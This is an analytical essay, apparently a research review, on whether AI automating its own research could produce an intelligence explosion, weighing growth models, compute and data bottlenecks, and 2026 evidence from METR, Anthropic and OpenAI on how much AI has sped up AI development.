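All these conditions treat improvement as continuous, with every gain in efficiency going straight back into research. In practice, a laboratory has to finish a new model before it can use it. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and it rules out a strict singularity unless it shrinks towards zero.

The size of the effect can be calculated by comparing two cases. In both, r is 1.2, no effort is duplicated, and there are enough digital workers to double the efficiency of their own software in three months. In the first case, the workers use each improvement as soon as they find it. In the second, the improvements take effect only at the end of every third month, when a new generation replaces the current workers.

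| Months | Efficiency if gains return at once | Efficiency if gains return every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 9.5 times | 4.3 times |
| 12 | 360 times | 24 times |
| 18 | 18 million times | 210 times |
| 21 | infinite since month 19 | 750 times |

Growth in the last column is still faster than exponential, since the first generation doubles efficiency and the seventh multiplies it by 3.6. By most definitions, this is an intelligence explosion. So r determines whether growth accelerates, and the generation time determines how sharply.

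Forethought thinks laboratories could shorten the generations over time. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to build a stronger model. But this splits one gain between two uses, and Forethought concedes that keeping r above 1 might leave too little to make every training run shorter than the last. A laboratory can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, which might deliver some of the gains within days.

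### Objections from philosophy

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, through recursive self-improvement, until it causes a break in human history. Thorstad argues that a claim this strong needs extraordinary evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect the opposite, because ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physical limits eventually stop any rapid growth.

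Each of these is a serious objection to Good's bare argument. They have less force against the growth models, which already include them. β represents ideas getting harder to find, and Tadepalli's human-only tasks represent the slow steps. Physical limits mean that r eventually falls below 1, but they would prevent an explosion only if they were close to the level at which AI can do its own research. Forethought doubts that they are, because it expects the first systems that can do all AI research to need far more computation for training than a human brain uses in growing up. This suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

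Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, in chess for example. Whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are built so that a lead of 400 points always means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or champions. A program that gains the same number of points each year therefore multiplies its odds against its earlier self by the same factor each year, which could equally be called exponential growth. The models avoid this problem by counting workers and tasks instead of points of intelligence, but a similar one remains, because someone still has to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one replaces.

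*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to such criticisms, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with AI safety. It also defends the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

The distinction matters for policy as well as theory. A loop with an r of 0.8 would not produce Good's explosion, but if it compressed five years of progress into two, governments and companies would have less than half the time to adjust. Thorstad's burden of proof also applies more to the strong version, because growth towards infinity is an extraordinary claim. It is much more ordinary to suggest that research might go several times as fast with a thousand times as many capable researchers. Smith (2026), in *Does it really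 matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, likewise doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on whether an explosion is coming.

### Five to ten times too weak

The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam is usually optimistic about technology. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology has. But Naam calculates that this feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away".

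If strength means r, Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2. None of the published ranges for AI goes below about 0.4, so Naam can't simply have taken a more cautious figure from the same studies. The difference doesn't come from an unusual theory either, because the estimate uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Trammell and Whitfill.

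Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems would be enough to accelerate AI progress without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Like Tadepalli, they separate gains in capability from gains in efficiency, but they use elasticities rather than building up the answer from individual research tasks. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If a 10% improvement in AI raised research output by 5%, the elasticity would be 0.5. A company could measure this without listing all its research tasks, though it would have to know how it divides its spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI workers.

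Chan and colleagues cite the same work to support a much less reassuring conclusion. They write that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

The two sides may differ partly because they make different assumptions about how much of the research AI does. Eth and Davidson assume full automation, as do Chan and colleagues in their calculation, so doubling software efficiency doubles research labour. Naam examines the feedback loop using current data, including figures from OpenAI. Doubling AI's efficiency adds much less labour while people still do most of the work. Anthropic, for example, reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision.

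The other assumption concerns how much chips contribute to AI research. Naam stresses that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. Nobody disputes this growth, but an estimate based on the number of researchers omits most of it. Ho and Whitfill guess from how companies divide their spending that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the input to AI research. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the workforce would then raise research effort by only 26%.

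Starting from an r of 1.2, these two assumptions are together enough to produce a shortfall as large as Naam's:

| Assumptions | Strength of the loop | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research, and chips don't limit it | 1.2 | strong enough |
| AI does all the research, and chips count for two thirds | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| AI does a quarter of the research, and chips don't limit it | 0.3 | 3.3 |
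| AI does a quarter of the research, and chips count for two thirds | 0.1 | 10 |

The share of research that AI does is changing fast. At Anthropic, it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26%. If the loop currently falls short because AI does too little of the research, much of that shortfall would disappear as AI took over more of the work.

Naam, however, means the argument to cover fully autonomous self-improvement as well. In that case only the second row still applies, and it gives a gap of 2.5, well below 5 to 10. Reaching that range would require a lower starting r, for instance by counting only the efficiency gains that don't depend on scale. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and calls for better data. It is quite plausible that the loop is several times too weak in 2026. For a laboratory that no longer needs human researchers, the argument depends mostly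 on whether digital researchers could keep finding improvements without more chips for their experiments.

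## Limits set by computing power, experiments and data

Researchers can rarely tell by thinking alone whether a new way of training a language model will work. They train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and repeat the test at larger sizes if the result looks promising. These tests require chips, and so does training the final model, which can occupy many of a company's chips for three months or more. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many digital researchers but no more chips, most of them would have to wait to run experiments. Progress could still speed up a great deal if extra thought can replace experiments.

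### How far thought can replace chips

Tadepalli applied the elasticity of substitution, σ, to research tasks, but it can also describe substitution between chips and research labour. The table shows what σ implies for a laboratory that adds labour but no chips. The calculation uses a standard formula from production theory and assumes that chips and labour matter equally at the start. It leaves out duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

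| σ | Research speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour (σ) is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of chips limits research output no matter how many researchers are added. This limit disappears if σ is above 1, because the two are then substitutes.

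In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They used yearly figures for DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their method is to look at what companies do when prices change. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will shift heavily towards chips. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. The equation is:

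ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an estimated σ of 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute. If that estimate is right, a software-driven explosion needs only an r above 1.

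Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. Suppose the price of compute halves and a laboratory uses ten times as much of it per researcher, but its largest model has also become ten times as big. Each researcher can then run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs five times as much. The laboratory has kept the same mix of people and experiments despite the higher price, as it would if it could not use more researchers in place of experiments. Measured only by compute per researcher, the same change would look like a ready substitution of compute for researchers.

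In this version, σ is estimated at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, because in that case a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion too.

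They also repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ if researchers need compute | σ if they need near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Neither column is very reliable. There are fewer than 30 observations, the staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements. The weakest figure is research compute, which the companies don't publish. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of full-size experiments each company could run never changes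 in the data. The second column therefore depends on changes in staff numbers, and can't show what happened when a company could run more or fewer experiments.

The first column is also less solid than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1, which by their own theory makes chips and labour complements. This might not matter much in practice, because the height of the ceiling depends on how far σ is below 1. With the assumptions of the earlier table, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 300 times the original speed, and progress could accelerate for a long time before coming near it.

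### Ways around the shortage

Developers already predict how large experiments will turn out by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. The curve usually tracks pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and broadest stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after that stage.

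These forecasts work best when the developer is enlarging a familiar design; new ideas are harder to judge. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others may work only at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, although the same method later greatly improved much larger models.

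If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest model, they can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this is a one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, researchers would have to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, offers some historical evidence that full-size experiments aren't essential for improving algorithms. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run each year fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument if the improvement came from research, but some of the improvement may have come from the growing size of the runs.

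Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But the laboratory's best model gains from the same improvement, and a full-size experiment still takes as many chips as before, as Chan and colleagues note. The extra experiments therefore help only if researchers can learn from models well below the frontier.

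Training time is a separate limit. If each training run takes three months, a laboratory can produce at most four new generations a year, and it can train several models at once only by giving each one fewer chips. Laboratories usually respond by continuing to improve a finished model, mainly through reinforcement learning.

There is strong evidence that methods applied after pretraining can make models more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. It uses the loss record that OpenAI's chief scientist published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in that record between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released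 almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those two releases seems to have come after pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that for a time such methods brought gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost.

A laboratory therefore needn't wait for a new pretraining run to get better digital workers. But this is weaker evidence that it could manage without more chips. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time as models that think for longer before answering, and longer thinking means the same chips can run fewer digital workers. The gains may also be uneven. Progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures of ability, but not on the fourth, which was based on a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement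 learning had not focused on that kind of task.

Sceptics also draw on estimates of σ from the rest of the economy. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which would cap AI research at roughly six times its present speed (see the first table). Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that this figure applies to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Their data also cover extra workers but not cleverer or faster ones. In an informal survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

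Davidson thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress at least tenfold, and concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This estimate is based on judgement and conversations with researchers, not measurement. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software progress alone will be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. In an essay that leans against an explosion because of compute limits, Epoch AI puts the chance of progress that large at about 15%, which is within Davidson's range even though their arguments differ.

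### Better data and larger computers

In its essay, Epoch AI also questions what earlier estimates of software progress have measured. Its best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50 times. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so at that rate the later model's software should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests that much of the difference came from better data and from a few inventions that help mainly at large scale.

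Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested how efficiency gains depend on scale by comparing the transformer with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times over the older design, mostly from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. No experiment used more than 10¹⁸ operations, so this last figure extrapolates by five orders of magnitude.

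If this is right, AI companies have gained more from old inventions every time they bought more chips, so past estimates of r would be too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. OpenAI may be a recent example. Its pretraining began to improve quickly in 2026 after years of little change, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes this to two years of accumulated research producing results just as the company managed to train larger models again. That is a forum commentator's reconstruction from public remarks, but it fits the pattern of old inventions yielding gains when more compute becomes available.

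Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the error is probably small, because companies compare models released only months apart. In an invented example, a company trains one model in 2025 and another in 2026 with three times as much compute. The old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match the newer model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If tested with only the 2025 compute, they might be 2.5 times as efficient.

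Even a correction of this size can change the outcome when r is close to 1. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, and that logarithm is about a quarter lower in the second calculation. An r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1, but Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall only to 1.4. AI companies could replace the invented numbers with real ones by running their new methods at last year's scale and publishing the results.

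The case for data has more direct support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is less than a doubling each year. That is far below Epoch AI's tenfold figure, perhaps because the experiments left out reinforcement learning, companies' private methods and anything that pays off only at large scale.

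Patel and Han warn that clean data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. They also think new designs have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small-scale measures of efficiency don't capture.

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would benefit more from progress through data than from progress through scale. Digital researchers could try many ways of filtering text, train small models on the results and keep whatever works. But they can gain only so much by filtering the same text. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and human experts may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them.

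AI systems can also produce data for other AI systems. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This method reproduces existing abilities with much less compute, but someone has to train the larger model first. To go beyond the larger model, a model needs another source of correct answers. In mathematics and programming, it can attempt a problem and have a computer check the result, and much of AI research also allows quick tests. Learning to choose research projects is slower when they take a year to succeed or fail, and many skills in biology and industry depend on slow experiments in the physical world.

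In a 2026 research note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list data, training compute, compute for running models, and experiments among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The slower loop through hardware

If a lack of chips does hold back digital researchers, they could try to get more chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes two ways AI could improve its own hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (manufacturing equipment). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

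More hardware would raise the limit on research even if labour and experiments were perfect complements. If a laboratory's stock of chips grew 2.5 times a year, it could run ten times as many experiments of a given size after two and a half years. But it would have to avoid using the new chips for a larger model, because full-size experiments on larger models need more computing power.

The r of about 5 for past chip research is based on spending on equipment as well as staff. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour increases, so it should be below 5 if digital researchers are added without new laboratories and machines.

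The larger difficulty is delay. A better training method can go into use within days or months, but a new chip has to be designed, tested, manufactured and installed in data centres. Suppose design takes two years and the later steps take three. If digital workers cut the design time to one month, the cycle still takes more than three years. Nesov, a forum commentator, forecasts that customers for a large Nvidia system announced for 2027 will complete only a fraction of their installations in 2028 and most of them in 2029. Improvements that suit existing factories arrive sooner than those that need new ones. Google made the quicker kind of improvement when it used AlphaEvolve to refine a circuit in its next chip, which didn't add any factories.

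Several shortages now limit the supply of working chips. One is the shortage of high-bandwidth memory behind Li and Bye's forecast. Only a few companies operate the specialised plants needed for advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. The chips also need electricity, and a new data centre may wait years for a grid connection, or for the transformers and turbines to supply its own power.

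Digital workers could ease some of these shortages without building anything, for example by reducing the number of faulty chips or getting the same work from less memory. To expand supply by a large factor, companies would need more factories and power stations. Building those takes physical labour, which AI could provide only with many capable robots.

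## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, so it should be possible to measure how much they speed it up. The best-known early attempt was a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects, which they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

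METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each group included no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because 30 to 50% of the programmers said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where it helped most. The original slowdown is therefore evidence about the tools of early 2025, but very weak evidence about those of late 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence about AI research consists of people's impressions of how fast they work.

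### Impressions and lines of code

In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be accurate, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. Someone who makes a chart in six minutes instead of an hour is working ten times as fast, but might not have made the chart at all without AI.

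Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could, without AI, do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, its coarse answer options and its counting of one missing response as a "no".

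Counting code avoids the problem of misperception but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI may write longer code for the same job, and people may ask for programs they would once have done without.

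Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless infers from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher at Anthropic gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The inference assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before 2025, and it needs a model of how code contributes to research. In a simple model where code and all other work matter equally, eight times the code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code counts for a quarter, output is multiplied by 1.7. If half of the code is now padding, these figures fall to 2 and 1.4.

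### What the companies have published

Anthropic has released other figures about its own research. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and in May 2026 it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

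The 52-fold speedup came from a test whose starting code had plenty of room for improvement, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train models 52 times as fast. By contrast, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's real training time by only 1%.

A more direct measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share alone doesn't show how much AI has sped up the work. If the 26% had taken none of the staff's time, and AI had given no help with the other 74%, the staff could have done about 1.35 times as much work. But AI also helps with much of the rest, so the overall gain could be well above 1.35 times.

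In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less confident in that judgement because its best models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how long a task their models can complete in real work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmarks imply tasks of 26.7 hours at a success rate of 80%. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. When the same models are compared on both measures, the gap narrows to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

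That is still an enormous difference, and Naam is right that it's a reason not to treat benchmark results as a description of real research. But models with a low internal figure can be useful for jobs longer than 12 minutes. Colleagues often give vague instructions, and some of what they ask for may be impossible, so even an excellent worker might not reach 80%. A model that completes half of its day-long tasks can also save a lot of time if people can quickly tell which ones it got right.

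### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders had little more than such figures until Anthropic invited METR to examine its records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measurements from training, the computing power used for each kind of training, staff numbers and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

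METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR measured the pace of improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which matters because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it.

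After October 2025, the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as it had since March 2024. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, give METR's own comparison, which is that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. The estimate moves a good deal with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, report the main alternatives:

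| How the pace is estimated | Compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7 times |
| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times |

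The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternative assumptions in the third row fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out a very slight acceleration. The team also based its overall judgement on non-public evidence, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure. In the main analysis, Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

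The interviews suggest that AI helps by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs of such contributions. METR also found no shortage of compute or data that would obviously stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

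Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR could mark what was redacted and controlled its own conclusions, so the result is stronger evidence than a company's statement about itself. However, the only evidence for a doubling that outsiders can see is one index with a wide range and the judgement of a team that wasn't unanimous.

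### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. Her argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

1. **From models to software.** Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the extra speed. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit of progress each per year. Doubling the total from two units to four then requires three units from software. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range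 to 2 to 3 times, because both the doubling and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. **From software to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, in a standard formula where output is the square root of their product. To make software improve two to three times as fast with no extra chips, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the start of the speed-up to today.** Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Human staff numbers still grow at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at double speed. After several months of this, Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps 10 times.

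Redwood describes this kind of speed-up, in which each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

The second step affects the result most. The table shows the labour speed-up it gives under other assumptions, using the same production theory as the earlier discussion of compute limits.

| How labour and chips combine | If software improves 2 times as fast | If software improves 3 times as fast |
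|---|---|---|
| Labour counts for two thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Equal importance (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour counts for one third | 8 times | 27 times |
| Equal at first, with σ at 0.71 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| Equal at first, with σ at 0.5 | only with unlimited labour | impossible |

The third row is based on Ho and Whitfill's guess about how important compute is. In the bottom row, chips and labour are such strong complements that no amount of extra labour could triple the pace of software improvement. So if AI labour has almost tripled that pace, the most pessimistic views about compute limits are wrong. Someone confident in those views should conclude that something else caused the acceleration.

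The argument also depends on the overall pace it starts from. If that pace is 1.4 times, the figure that includes other developers' models, software would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour would need to rise about threefold.

Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up fits what Anthropic's employees say. In informal emoji polls in October, they put the average gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Agreement with a poll adds little, because programmers in an earlier trial thought they were 20% faster when they were actually slower. The conclusion that AI is already worth several times the human staff's own effort depends on AI labour having caused a doubling and on research working roughly as the formula assumes.

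### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at 4 to 10 times the earlier one. Each further drop in loss usually takes a larger increase in compute than the last, so the decline would ordinarily have been expected to slow.

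A sevenfold change in the slope doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Much of the contrast arises because the loss had improved so little while OpenAI's gains came from reinforcement learning. The timing also fits gw's explanation that two years of accumulated research produced results all at once. The bend coincides with a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described in those terms. gw calls this the explanation to beat, and it doesn't require AI to have sped up the research. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Its author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

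Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before then. The article adds that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a bend to match OpenAI's. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so scores can rise while loss stays flat, and the two need not speed up together. This is a hypothesis, and it means that OpenAI's record can't be used to confirm the doubling at Anthropic.

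Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Such a burst would be much better evidence of a feedback loop than the 2026 bend, if OpenAI could show which discoveries came from AI.

### Longer tasks and uneven scales

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that METR's time horizon, the length of task that public models complete half the time, now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. It reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to a METR progress report (2026), most of the older tasks took people eight hours or less, so they could no longer measure the best models well.

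Models did much worse on tasks where quality was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is an important part of research, and a model that can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one would choose badly.

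A trend of tenfold a year is very fast, but it isn't clearly accelerating. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's previous update, already gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2025, compared with seven months in the original estimate. If AI had doubled the pace of progress across the industry since then, and the horizon tracked that progress, the doubling time should have fallen to less than two months. Progress on one company's internal models could still have sped up without much effect on the trend for public models across the industry.

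Such comparisons assume that equal distances on a scale represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this isn't true of any measure of AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains. An AI developer would seem to speed up while its models were in the easier range, even if it did nothing differently.

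The same problem affects the figure of 1.9 times, because a claim that progress has doubled compares points earned on easier benchmarks with points earned on harder ones. The estimate therefore ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how difficult the tasks are assumed to be. By contrast, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take on each task moved the doubling time by less than 10%, although it could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

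### Whose interests the numbers serve

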